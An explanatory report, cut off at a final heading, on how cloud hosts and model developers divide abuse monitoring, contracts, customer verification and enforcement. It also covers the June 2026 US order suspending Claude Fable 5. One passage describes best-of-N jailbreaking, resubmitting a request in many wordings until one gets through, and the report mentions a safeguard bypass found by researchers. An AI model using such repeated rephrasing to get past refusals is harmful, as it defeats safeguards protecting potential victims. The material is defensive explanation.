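# How cloud platforms police misuse of the AI models they host

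## Who runs a hosted model and who can stop a customer using it

Cloud companies rent out computers, storage and software over the internet. The three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell access to AI models, which are programs that produce text, code or images in response to a written instruction, or prompt. Amazon sells this access through Amazon Bedrock, part of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Microsoft sells it through Microsoft Foundry on its Azure cloud, and Google sells it through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Many of the models come from other companies, mainly Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models.

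Most customers use these models for ordinary work such as writing software or answering enquiries. A few use them to write fraudulent emails or break into other people's networks. All three clouds forbid such misuse and reserve the right to cut a customer off. In practice, their power to do so depends on who runs the model and who can read the traffic, which varies between clouds and even between services on the same cloud.

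### Four roles

The developer is the company that built the model. The host is the cloud company that runs the model on its platform and sells access to it. The customer is the person or organisation that pays for the use through a cloud account, and the end user is whoever uses the product the customer built on the model. One company can hold two of these roles. Google both develops and hosts the Gemini models, while it hosts Claude on the same platform but Anthropic is the developer.

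The host has a contract with the customer but usually not with the end user. It generally cannot tell end users apart, because all their requests arrive through a single account. Hosts therefore hold the customer responsible. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes customers responsible for what their end users put into a model as well as for their own prompts. Microsoft's *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) announced a tool that gives customers some insight into potentially abusive end users, but the customer still has to deal with them.

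### The path of one request

For example, a bank might run an advice chatbot on a hosted model. When an account holder types a question, the bank's software adds its own instructions, attaches a credential (a key, token or login that lets software use the bank's cloud account) and sends everything to the host. The bank is the first party that can read the question or block it.

The host first checks the request's credential and learns which account is calling which model. It can refuse the request at this point without examining the prompt, for instance because the key is invalid or the account has used up its quota. On Bedrock, some developers grant access to their models only if AWS can store and review traffic, and AWS's *Data retention* explains that a request to such a model fails if the customer's settings forbid this. None of these checks establishes who is sending the request, so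 a thief with a working key passes them as easily as the account's owner.

An input filter then checks the prompt, usually with a set of classifiers, which are programs that score a prompt or an output for a kind of harm. For the models that Microsoft sells directly, its *Content filtering overview* lists classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with four severity levels. If a prompt crosses the threshold, the service returns an error and doesn't pass the prompt to the model. Bedrock leaves more of this to the customer. Its Guardrails product filters prompts and outputs at thresholds that the customer chooses, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* credits it with blocking up to 88% of harmful content. A bank can use Guardrails to restrain its end users, but a customer who means harm can leave it off, and an intruder with enough access to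 the bank's account can remove it. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* says that GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, can flag the removal. AWS separately checks images for apparent child sexual abuse material and may itself block the request.

Next, the model answers or refuses. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and such a refusal normally comes back as an ordinary reply. No person has to read the exchange as it happens.

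The output passes through a second filter. If the customer asked for the reply in one piece, Microsoft's filter ordinarily withholds a harmful reply and marks the response as filtered. Many applications instead stream the reply, showing each segment as soon as it is ready. The stream stops when the filter detects a problem, but the end user may already have read a good part of the answer. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it, evidently because Microsoft would rather let some replies through unchecked than interrupt customers' applications. The response then carries an error notice that the customer's software can check for.

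Finally, the host meters use and bills the customer's account. Usage figures don't include what anyone wrote, but the host has them even when it cannot see the content. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* notes that Google records token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models process) and response times even for customers whose prompts it does not store.

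The host may also check customer traffic for signs of misuse, often after the reply has gone out. This is called abuse monitoring, and it is automated, sometimes with human review. The bank can lose its account as a result, whereas a filter would block only a single reply.

### How hosts and developers divide the work

On Bedrock, AWS runs the models that developers supply. It keeps one Model Deployment Account for each developer in each AWS Region (a geographical group of data centres). AWS's *Data protection* stated in April 2026 that the Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts and copies the developer's software into them. Developers cannot access the accounts, so they cannot see logs, prompts or outputs. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic's staff cannot access the machines that run Claude there. Developers could still receive statistics,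 because AWS reserved the right in the April 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* to share anonymised classifier metrics with them.

This separation became harder to maintain in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as its first Covered Models, its label for models capable enough that it requires stored traffic and extra monitoring on every platform. AWS at first told customers that using these models meant instructing it to "retain and share data with model providers". By November it had withdrawn that requirement. AWS now stores the traffic itself, its own staff may review what the classifiers flag, and the developer receives none of it. Anthropic still requires the review, though AWS carries it out. A developer that cannot see into Bedrock can therefore set the terms on which anyone uses its model there. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states as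 a general principle that the policies "follow the model" onto other companies' clouds.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes another way for AWS customers to buy Claude, in which Anthropic operates the service and AWS supplies the login, access controls and billing. Anthropic sets the quotas and handles the prompts. AWS warns customers that the service is a third-party offering outside its standard compliance programmes. Customers can therefore get the same models from either of two services on AWS, and their choice determines which company handles their prompts.

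Microsoft makes a similar distinction inside Foundry. It runs what it calls Azure Direct Models, which include OpenAI's, filters their traffic and has its own employees review suspicious cases. OpenAI gets no prompts or outputs. In March 2025 Microsoft could still say that the developers of all the models it hosted had no access, "including close partners like OpenAI", but this is not true of Claude. Microsoft sells access to Claude in Foundry, with customers logging in and paying through Azure, but states that Anthropic operates the service and processes the data. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* adds that some Claude models can run on Azure's machines, while the Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's. Even when a model runs on Azure's machines, Anthropic can review content that its safety systems flag. Microsoft also says that it evaluates the models it sells directly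 and has not evaluated Anthropic's.

Google monitors the use of its own models and, with some help, of other companies' models. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets out separate procedures for the two groups. Google designates the most capable outside models, including Claude Fable and OpenAI's current flagship families, as "Advanced AI". To use one, a customer must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, under which Google stores prompts and outputs outside the customer's account and reviews them. OpenAI decides which customers Google may exempt from this storage when they use OpenAI's models.

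It is unclear whether Anthropic can see the traffic stored on Google Cloud. Google tells customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that they must enable sharing of this data with Anthropic, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs inside Google's environment, and Google says that both it and developers use investigative tools on logged data. Google's statement may also be left over from June, when AWS had the same rule. It names only the two models released that month and neither of their successors.

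| Service, late 2026 | Who runs the model | Who monitors for abuse | Does an outside developer get prompts and outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | No |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
| Foundry, Azure Direct Models | Microsoft | Microsoft | No |
| Foundry, Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
| Google Cloud, Gemini | Google | Google | No outside developer |
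| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from others | Google | Google, with developers' tools | Unclear for Claude |

The company that runs a hosted model is usually also the one that can stop a customer using it. AWS may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock. Microsoft may slow down or suspend the account or subscription in which it found abuse. Google may end a customer's access to all Google Cloud services. For a company that keeps its website and databases there, that is a far heavier penalty than losing a model. A developer that operates its own service can refuse to serve a customer directly, but on Bedrock it would presumably have to go through AWS. Anthropic says that its enforcement systems apply to all traffic to Covered Models. Since its staff cannot enter Bedrock, enforcement there can only consist of automated checks that AWS runs or decisions that AWS makes under Anthropic's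 conditions.

### Four ways to reach a model

The most direct route is the developer's own API, the interface through which a customer's software calls the model. The developer is also the host, so it has the customer's content and account details and can compare them with the history of every other direct customer. It can also collect information at sign-up. For example, a new customer of Claude Platform on AWS, which works in nearly the same way as the direct API, must give Anthropic an organisation name, a country and an intended use.

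In a managed service such as Bedrock, the host and the model's developer each see only part of a customer's activity. The host can examine the traffic on its own platform and knows what else the customer does in its cloud, but it does not know what the same people do on a rival cloud or through the developer's API. The developer may receive very little information about use on the host's platform. For third-party models that Microsoft runs as a pay-per-use service, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* says that prompts and outputs stay with Microsoft, although it may give the developer customers' contact details and the volume of their use. The stated reason is to let the developer contact customers about the model, which sounds more like a sales purpose than a safety one.

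Customers can also rent machines from a cloud company and run a model on them themselves, if the model's developer has released its weights (the file of numbers that training produces). Microsoft's version puts the weights on virtual machines reserved for one customer, who manages them. The cloud company knows what kind of machine the customer has rented, for how long, and roughly how much data goes in and out. The customer controls the software that handles prompts and outputs, and the cloud company's filters don't check them unless the customer installs one. The company can still switch the machine off, but it will have to act on something other than the prompts, such as a complaint from a victim.

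When a customer runs a model on its own hardware, there is no host. Microsoft's terms for downloaded models specify only that whoever downloads a model is responsible for how it handles data. The only remaining limits on misuse are the developer's licence, which the developer cannot enforce by technical means, and any refusals trained into the model, which a determined user can often remove with further training.

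The last two routes limit what monitoring on the second route can achieve. AWS stores flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models but exempts gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. AWS doesn't explain the exemption, but one plausible reason is that someone misusing these models could notice the monitoring and use the same model elsewhere.

### The safety layer and its four parts

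Cloud platforms policed their customers long before they sold AI models. Spammers rented servers to send mail, fraudsters put up fake bank pages, and others used cloud storage to spread malware. The platforms banned all of this, took complaints, restricted outgoing mail and shut down offending machines. It helped that victims could report the harm and that anyone could inspect the evidence, such as a web page or a file that matched known malware. But a model's output goes back to the customer who asked for it, and the eventual target of a phishing email can't tell which model wrote it, if any did. The same output can also be innocent or criminal depending on who wants it. For example, code that exploits a software flaw is a normal request from a security tester. The host's own machines also produce the material, whereas before they only stored or carried it. Matching files against known ones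 can still be used for images of child sexual abuse, and AWS listed it for that purpose in April 2026, alongside classifiers.

The safety layer is the set of controls that a host or developer places around a model, separate from the model's own refusals. A refusal deals with one request, and the model keeps no record of it, so the same person can rephrase and try again. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits the same request in hundreds of slightly different wordings, hoping that one gets through. Each attempt may look minor on its own, but a system that can connect them to one account can detect the pattern and act against the account as well as the request.

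The layer has four parts: rules, verification, detection and enforcement. The rules are the contract terms that restrict what a customer may do, and without them the host has no agreed grounds to act. Verification establishes who the customer is and sometimes why they want the model. It depends on the rules, which determine which customers and purposes are acceptable. On Google Cloud, for example, a security team can enrol certain Claude models in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and its use of those models is then subject to the stricter "Advanced AI" logging.

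Platforms monitor traffic for breaches, and they rely on customer verification when the same prompt would be legitimate from one customer and alarming from another. Enforcement ranges from a warning to the loss of the account. A platform can act only on what it detects, and closing an account has a lasting effect only if the person behind it cannot open another. When AWS's systems find a possible violation, AWS may email the address on the account to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend a customer who does not reply. An honest company could lose its service because nobody checks that mailbox, and a suspended customer who used a false name can sign up again.

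## The rules customers agree to

A bank that runs its chatbot on Claude through Bedrock accepts at least six documents. Four come from AWS and apply whichever model the bank picks: a customer agreement, terms for individual services, a general acceptable use policy and a policy on AI. Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy also apply because the bank uses Claude.

### The contracts behind each cloud

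The Customer Agreement, which AWS (2026) revised in June, makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts. It also binds them to the Acceptable Use Policy, which AWS (2021) wrote for all its services. That policy has six prohibitions, on such things as fraud, spam and breaking into networks. The Responsible AI Policy from AWS (2025) adds seven more for AI services, including other companies' models. It also requires human oversight and testing when customers use AI for decisions that affect people's rights, health or safety.

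Under the Bedrock section of its Service Terms, AWS treats customers who use another company's model as having agreed to that company's terms. The clause was still there in October 2026, according to *Bedrock third-party model terms apply*, a record by the contract-tracking service ConductAtlas. If AWS's own documents conflict, the Service Terms override the Customer Agreement, which overrides the policies.

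These texts also set the stated limits of AWS's monitoring. Until June 2026, the Service Terms described automated tools that looked for "harmful content", including possible breaches of AWS's or developers' policies. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded the replacement wording, which lets AWS store traffic only to detect activity that violates those policies or terms. A use that hurts people but breaches none of these documents would fall outside that purpose.

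Customers have to keep up with frequent changes to the terms. AWS can amend its agreement by posting a new version, and customers accept it by continuing to use the service. By October 2026, ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms* listed 26 captured versions of those terms, though many of the changes had nothing to do with AI. Anthropic normally gives Bedrock customers 30 days' notice of changes to its own terms.

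Customers of Microsoft Foundry accept Microsoft's Product Terms, which include a general acceptable use policy, and its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. Microsoft created the code in February 2025 by merging three earlier ones, and issued version 2.0 that April. The code is much more detailed than AWS's policy, with 21 restrictions on use and a separate list of forbidden content. Microsoft adds model-specific terms for some of the outside models it sells.

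Claude on Foundry again works differently, because Anthropic operates it. The software company Optro's list of the rules behind its AI features, *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), gives Microsoft's code for OpenAI's models and Anthropic's policy for Claude. Even attentive customers can find this hard to follow. In *Clarification Need*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Meyer (2026) asked whether Anthropic's policy or a contract between Microsoft and Anthropic governed the data that Anthropic keeps.

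Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to any Google product that refers to it. The policy groups its prohibitions under four headings and ends with an unusually broad exception, which lets Google permit an otherwise forbidden use for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. The safety addendum also applies to the most capable outside models.

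### What the hosts forbid

The three hosts forbid broadly similar things, but the exact wording matters in borderline cases. The AWS column below draws on all four AWS documents, the Microsoft column on the Microsoft code, and the Google column on the Google policy.

| Subject | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control | No specific clause; general ban on inflicting harm | No specific clause; bans on inciting violence and aiding violent extremism |
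| Cyberattack | No violating the security of any network, system or device | No content that supports unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns | No content that facilitates phishing, malware or disruption of services |
| Sexual content involving children | No child sexual exploitation or grooming | No such content, even where the law allows it; no grooming | No content relating to child sexual abuse or exploitation |
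| Fraud | No fraud, intentional deception or unauthorised impersonation | No harmful deception, fake accounts or impersonation without consent | No frauds, scams or deceptive impersonation |
| Surveillance | No unlawful tracking, monitoring or identification | No unlawful surveillance, and no ongoing surveillance without valid consent | No tracking or monitoring without consent |
| Training rival models | No generating content expressly to train an AI model, unless the service permits it | No clause in the code | No clause in the policy |
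| Control of end users | Answer for them, and suspend any known violator at once | Screen for fraudulent users, control inputs and outputs, take reports of abuse | No clause in the policy |

Where the Microsoft code or the Google policy has no clause, the customer's wider cloud contract may still contain one.

None of the three hosts mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons in these documents. A customer who sought help with such a weapon would still breach the general bans on illegal activity or serious harm, but the explicit prohibitions come from the models' developers. Meta's terms for its Llama models on Foundry, for instance, prohibit use in nuclear applications and refer to the US laws on chemical and biological weapons.

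The providers' cyberattack clauses differ in how they apply to security testers. Microsoft's clause covers "unlawful" attacks, so it doesn't rule out testing a client's network with permission. AWS forbids violating a network's security, which an authorised test arguably doesn't do. Google forbids content that facilitates malware, regardless of who requests it, so the same tester might need Google to use its discretion to make an exception.

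The AWS rule on training covers content generated to train any AI model, whereas Anthropic's Bedrock terms forbid using Claude to train competing models. Both rules depend on the customer's purpose, which a host can rarely tell from a single prompt.

### Responsibility for end users

Customers are responsible for what their end users do. Under its Customer Agreement, AWS treats anything a customer permits or helps someone else to do as the customer's own act. A customer who learns of an end user's violation must immediately suspend that person's access. AWS doesn't expressly require customers to look for violations, but it may consider what processes a customer had for preventing or finding prohibited activity when deciding whether the customer has breached the Acceptable Use Policy.

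Microsoft requires customers to have measures that detect fraudulent behaviour when people create accounts and while they use the product. Customers must also test their applications continuously and give users a way to report abuse.

Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, goes further in its terms for Microsoft's customers. Those customers must make every end user accept an enforceable agreement, monitor for abuse, and either filter content or review images before distributing them. They must also remove any end user whom Black Forest Labs reasonably suspects of a breach. A small business that adds an image generator to its website takes on much of a platform's policing work, and few probably have the staff for it.

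Suppose an account holder asks the bank's chatbot to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The account holder has no contract with AWS or Anthropic, so they breach only the bank's own terms, if those cover such requests. But Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids making malware, and the seller's agreement in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* obliges the customer, here the bank, and its users to comply with that policy. If Claude writes the program, the bank breaches its agreement with Anthropic, even though nobody at the bank wanted this.

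The bank may also be in breach of its agreement with AWS, which requires it to ensure that end users follow AWS's policies. Those policies forbid illegal activity and attacks on other people's systems. If Claude refuses, it is less clear whether the bank is in breach. The Responsible AI Policy forbids prompting a model to act against AWS's policies, and this ban can cover an unsuccessful attempt. The policy also forbids customers to "facilitate or allow" such use, but a bank with reasonable controls could argue that it did neither.

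Several companies can then act:

- The bank can block the account holder, and must do so once it knows of the violation.
- AWS can suspend the bank's access if the use poses a security risk, could create liability, or puts the bank in material breach. Its agreement also lets it suspend a single end user, if it can identify one.
- Anthropic can suspend the bank's use of Claude, presumably through AWS, if it reasonably believes that the bank or any of its users is violating the policy.

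With some exceptions, both contracts require the bank, as the customer, to defend AWS or Anthropic and cover losses if a victim of the ransomware sues them.

The terms of Cohere, another developer on Bedrock, make explicit a power that Anthropic's terms only imply. Cohere may require the host to suspend a customer it reasonably suspects of a material breach, normally after giving the customer 14 days to fix the problem. It can demand faster action where it sees a risk of irreparable harm. But the terms give Cohere no access to prompts or outputs, except what it receives when a customer asks for technical support, so it will rarely have grounds for suspicion unless the host or someone outside provides them.

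The chain often includes more companies. Hyland, a software company, builds AI features on Bedrock for its own business customers. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) makes the models behind those features subject to AWS's Service Terms and, where applicable, the developer's terms. An employee of one of Hyland's customers may therefore be working under rules from their employer, Hyland, AWS and the model's developer.

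### When host and developer rules differ

Customers who use another company's model on Bedrock must follow both AWS's own agreement and any terms that come with the model. A use that one prohibits is still prohibited if the other allows it, so customers in effect have to follow the stricter rule on each point.

The model developer's rules are often stricter than the cloud platform's. AWS's own policies don't forbid nudity between consenting adults, but the licence for Stability AI's image models on Bedrock prohibits even bare breasts. AWS lets customers use AI for medical advice if they add suitable safeguards, while Stability AI forbids it altogether. A hospital that used a Stability AI model for medical advice could therefore breach its licence while complying with every AWS policy.

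The host's rules can also be stricter than the developer's. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what the model is used for. A Bedrock customer still may not use R1 to imitate a real person's voice or likeness without consent, because AWS's policy covers every model AWS provides.

Each host writes its own policy, so the same model can come with different rules on different clouds. Microsoft prohibits sexually explicit content and erotic chatbots outright, while AWS prohibits sexual imagery made without consent and anything that exploits children. A company could presumably run an erotic chatbot for adults on a permissively licensed model on Bedrock, but not on Foundry.

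### Who enforces an open-weight licence

A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has released) can stop a user, but the licence belongs to the developer.

On Bedrock, Anthropic, Cohere and Stability AI sell their own models, while AWS sells Llama, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. AWS attaches the developer's terms as additional conditions on the models it sells, so a customer who buys Gemma from AWS also agrees to Google's terms.

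Microsoft states more clearly who can enforce these conditions. It names Meta as a third-party beneficiary of the Llama terms "with the right to enforce" them, so Meta can sue a customer over a contract that Meta did not sign. xAI and Black Forest Labs have the same right for their models. Microsoft doesn't name Mistral AI as a beneficiary in the terms for Mistral's models, though customers must cover Mistral's losses if their misuse leads to a claim against it.

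A developer would need to know about a breach to use such a right. AWS may tell developers about a customer's use of their models, but not the content, and the volume of use alone seldom shows what the customer is doing. AWS's Service Terms allow it to look for violations of developers' policies but do not require it to.

Some open-weight models come with almost no developer rules for the host to enforce. OpenAI's usage policy for gpt-oss requires users only to comply with the law, so it adds nothing to the host's own rules. Meta's licence sets more conditions, but some are commercial, such as the requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users get separate permission.

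### What researchers have found about such policies

Kevin Klyman's 2024 paper *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compares the policies of 30 developers of large general-purpose models. Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions and found that their number and subject varied widely between developers. Companies that build on several models therefore have to reconcile several sets of rules, as Optro's list illustrates. Some restrictions also serve the developer's business interests, notably those that keep competitors from using a model. Klyman concluded that the policies are hard to enforce and that developers rarely disclose how they enforce them. Strict enforcement can also shut out researchers and block beneficial uses.

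Later that year, the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights and outputs, which leaves it unclear what a licence gives permission for. Contract claims may fail as well, since US copyright law can override state-law claims that try to create similar rights. They found that developers had suspended accounts but that none had sued for damages or an injunction over these terms.

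Their argument is most damaging to licences for downloaded weights, where a lawsuit is nearly the only remedy. A host can stop answering requests, and the customer would then have to bring the lawsuit. Cutting off access is a weaker way to enforce restrictions on what customers do with outputs they already hold, such as training a rival model, because they may have all the data they need by then.

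### Exceptions for governments

Police forces, armies and intelligence agencies sometimes want a model for work that the standard policies forbid. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* sets out a procedure for public-sector customers, which starts with checking whether the developer's policy allows their use. Developers differ on uses such as surveillance, facial recognition and predictive policing. Agencies that buy through AWS can ask the developer for an exception to some limits, but others are absolute.

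Developers have made exceptions to their rules for government work. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, but it kept its bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations. In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors, although its licence forbids military use. Microsoft's terms for Llama still contained the military ban in June 2026, so a defence contractor using Llama on Microsoft's Foundry platform would be wise to get Meta's permission in writing.

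Hosts also impose rules that apply only to governments, which can be stricter than the rules for everyone else. Microsoft forbids facial recognition by or for state and local police in the United States. AWS has a moratorium on police use of its Rekognition face-comparison tool in criminal investigations, except to help find missing persons. But Microsoft lets law enforcement agencies under judicial oversight infer sensitive information about people where other customers would need explicit consent.

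A dispute in early 2026 showed how much a developer's policy can matter even when the customer reaches the model through other companies. The US defence department had access to Claude partly through Palantir, a defence software company whose service ran on AWS. The department demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. AWS's standard policy also forbids an AI service to perform a lethal function without human authorisation or control, so even with Anthropic's consent the department would have needed AWS's agreement, unless its contract already provided for this.

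## Checking who the customer is

A bank that opens a cloud account for its chatbot gives the host an email address, a payment method and sometimes evidence of its business identity. A working email address shows only that someone reads the mail, and a valid card shows only that the first bill will probably be paid. Company papers can show that a business exists, but not who will write the prompts. The host decides whether to accept the account using checks that suit a seller mainly worried about getting paid.

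A know-your-customer check for AI models goes further by verifying a customer's identity, ownership or purpose, before or during service. The term comes from banking, where the law requires banks to establish who their customers are and, for companies, who owns them. Hosts and developers do some of this checking when a customer asks for a particular model, and more when the model is especially capable.

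### Enabling a model

Customers who want Anthropic's models on Bedrock have to fill in a use-case form. Microsoft has a registration process called Limited Access for certain services. New customers of Claude Platform on AWS are also asked what they intend to do with the model.

The customer supplies all this evidence, and a dishonest one can copy the description of an honest business. The form is still somewhat useful because it records a stated purpose. If a company that registered to summarise insurance claims starts asking for code that exploits software flaws, the mismatch is a reason to look closer, and the false statement makes it easier to justify closing the account.

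Even a form filled out honestly describes only how the customer plans to use the model. A bank can truthfully write "customer service chatbot" and still have an account holder who asks the chatbot for ransomware. Someone who steals the bank's credential can use the model without filling out the form.

### Programmes for approved users

Some models, such as Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, are available only to partners the developer has approved. Anthropic applies this limit on every platform. Customers have to ask their Anthropic account team for access, so Anthropic decides who gets it even where a cloud company handles login and billing.

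Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. In effect, Anthropic removes some filters for organisations it knows well and keeps them for everyone else because it cannot tell who they are.

The same reasoning applies to vetted access for cybersecurity and biology work. An alarming question about a virus may come from a vaccine laboratory, and vetting the customer provides context that the prompt lacks. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program vets security teams for this reason. The US government has also turned to vetting. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had been asked to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

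These programmes admit fewer applicants, so developers can require better evidence. But a developer that approves a security company has not examined each of the company's employees and contractors, and an intruder in the company's network would gain the same access.

### Location and ownership

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China and Russia. The terms Anthropic (2024) set for cloud customers using Claude on Google's Vertex AI already limited use to supported countries.

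A company can get round a country restriction by setting up a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic tried to prevent this in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary would find this hard to resist. It also worried that these companies would use Claude to improve competing models. The Decoder, a technology news site, called the change the first of its kind by a major US AI company.

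Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. The company had announced it in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which presented most of that year's changes as clarifications. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the page on supported regions with its May version and found no difference, although Russian media had reported the policy as a new ban.

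The policy excludes people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, and those companies' employees in other countries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the policy also excludes companies with headquarters there, and companies elsewhere that are majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations in an unsupported region.

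The hypothetical cases below apply these rules to Germany, where Anthropic offers Claude.

| User | Eligible? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian citizen living in Berlin and working for a German company | Yes | Proof of residence and employer |
| German citizen visiting Moscow | Not while there | Location of the connection |
| German citizen in Berlin working for a company registered in Russia | No | Employment records |
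| German company, 60% owned by a Chinese company | No | Share register |
| German company with two Chinese corporate shareholders, each holding 30% | Probably not, since together they hold a majority | Share register, and where each shareholder is based |
| German company with a 40% Chinese shareholder who appoints most of the board | No, because of control | Shareholders' agreement |

Indirect ownership is harder to assess. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a German software business. The Chinese company's share of the business is 36% (60% of 60%), which looks safe. But the Chinese company controls both, because it can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the business's other owners. A host that checked only the business's direct shareholders would see the holding company and might miss the Chinese company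 behind it.

None of the cases in the table depends on the customer's nationality, but the evidence Anthropic gets is often a passport. Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale can lead to a check, and the user may have to provide a government ID and a selfie. These can establish who someone is but not where they live, since a person with a Chinese passport could live in Shanghai or Berlin.

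Users described inconsistent results. One said they passed a review with a Chinese passport but Anthropic later revoked their access. Another passed on 31 October, then lost the account after a second review on 12 November. Others with Chinese passports kept their access. In late October, Meduza reported similar complaints from people whose accounts Anthropic had closed after they showed Russian passports. Some of these users may have been in China or Russia at the time, in which case the closures followed the rules. Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by 12 November, so outsiders cannot tell how often it makes mistakes.

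Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) noted that Anthropic's regional rules also cover models that customers reach through cloud platforms and resellers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to cloud customers too. But a Bedrock customer's account is with AWS, so AWS would probably have to trace the customer's shareholders for the ownership rule to have much effect. A barred company's German subsidiary, with a German address and bank card, looks like any other German company, and barred companies have found several ways to keep using Claude.

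Since 20 November, OpenAI has required approval for intermediary services that connect users directly to its models, such as routers, which pass each request to one of several models. EconoTimes reported that these services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. This gives OpenAI a known company to hold responsible, but OpenAI still depends on that company to identify its users.

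### The June 2026 export control order

Anthropic's regional policy is a contract term, and the company can close an account later if it finds a breach. In June 2026 the US government imposed a much stricter rule.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, it received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The government was using export controls, laws that can require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. Letting a foreign national use controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export under these laws, known as a "deemed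 export".

The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way Amazon researchers had found to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered the problem minor. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in the researchers' report.

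CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out that the US order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). AWS revoked access in all its Regions. Keeping the models available only in its US data centres would not have kept foreigners out, since they can use those too.

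Fable 5 stayed available for hours after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to it. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute, and his *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records the first failure at 9:59pm Eastern Time, 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error message named one of them as an alternative.

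The order surprised many people in the industry. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or taking an extreme view of national security. Ball found it absurd to keep the British from using the best American models while favouring the sale of advanced chips to China. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected the order to drive Chinese-born researchers out of American laboratories. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

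Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, which GovCon Wire described as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted the Commerce Secretary's letter, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports, "including deemed export". Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, while the company was still working to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

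Nobody had solved the problem of checking nationality by then. Anthropic had instead trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more innocent coding requests. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government had first restricted who could use the model, and it dropped that restriction after Anthropic changed what the model would answer.

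### Why nationality is hard to check

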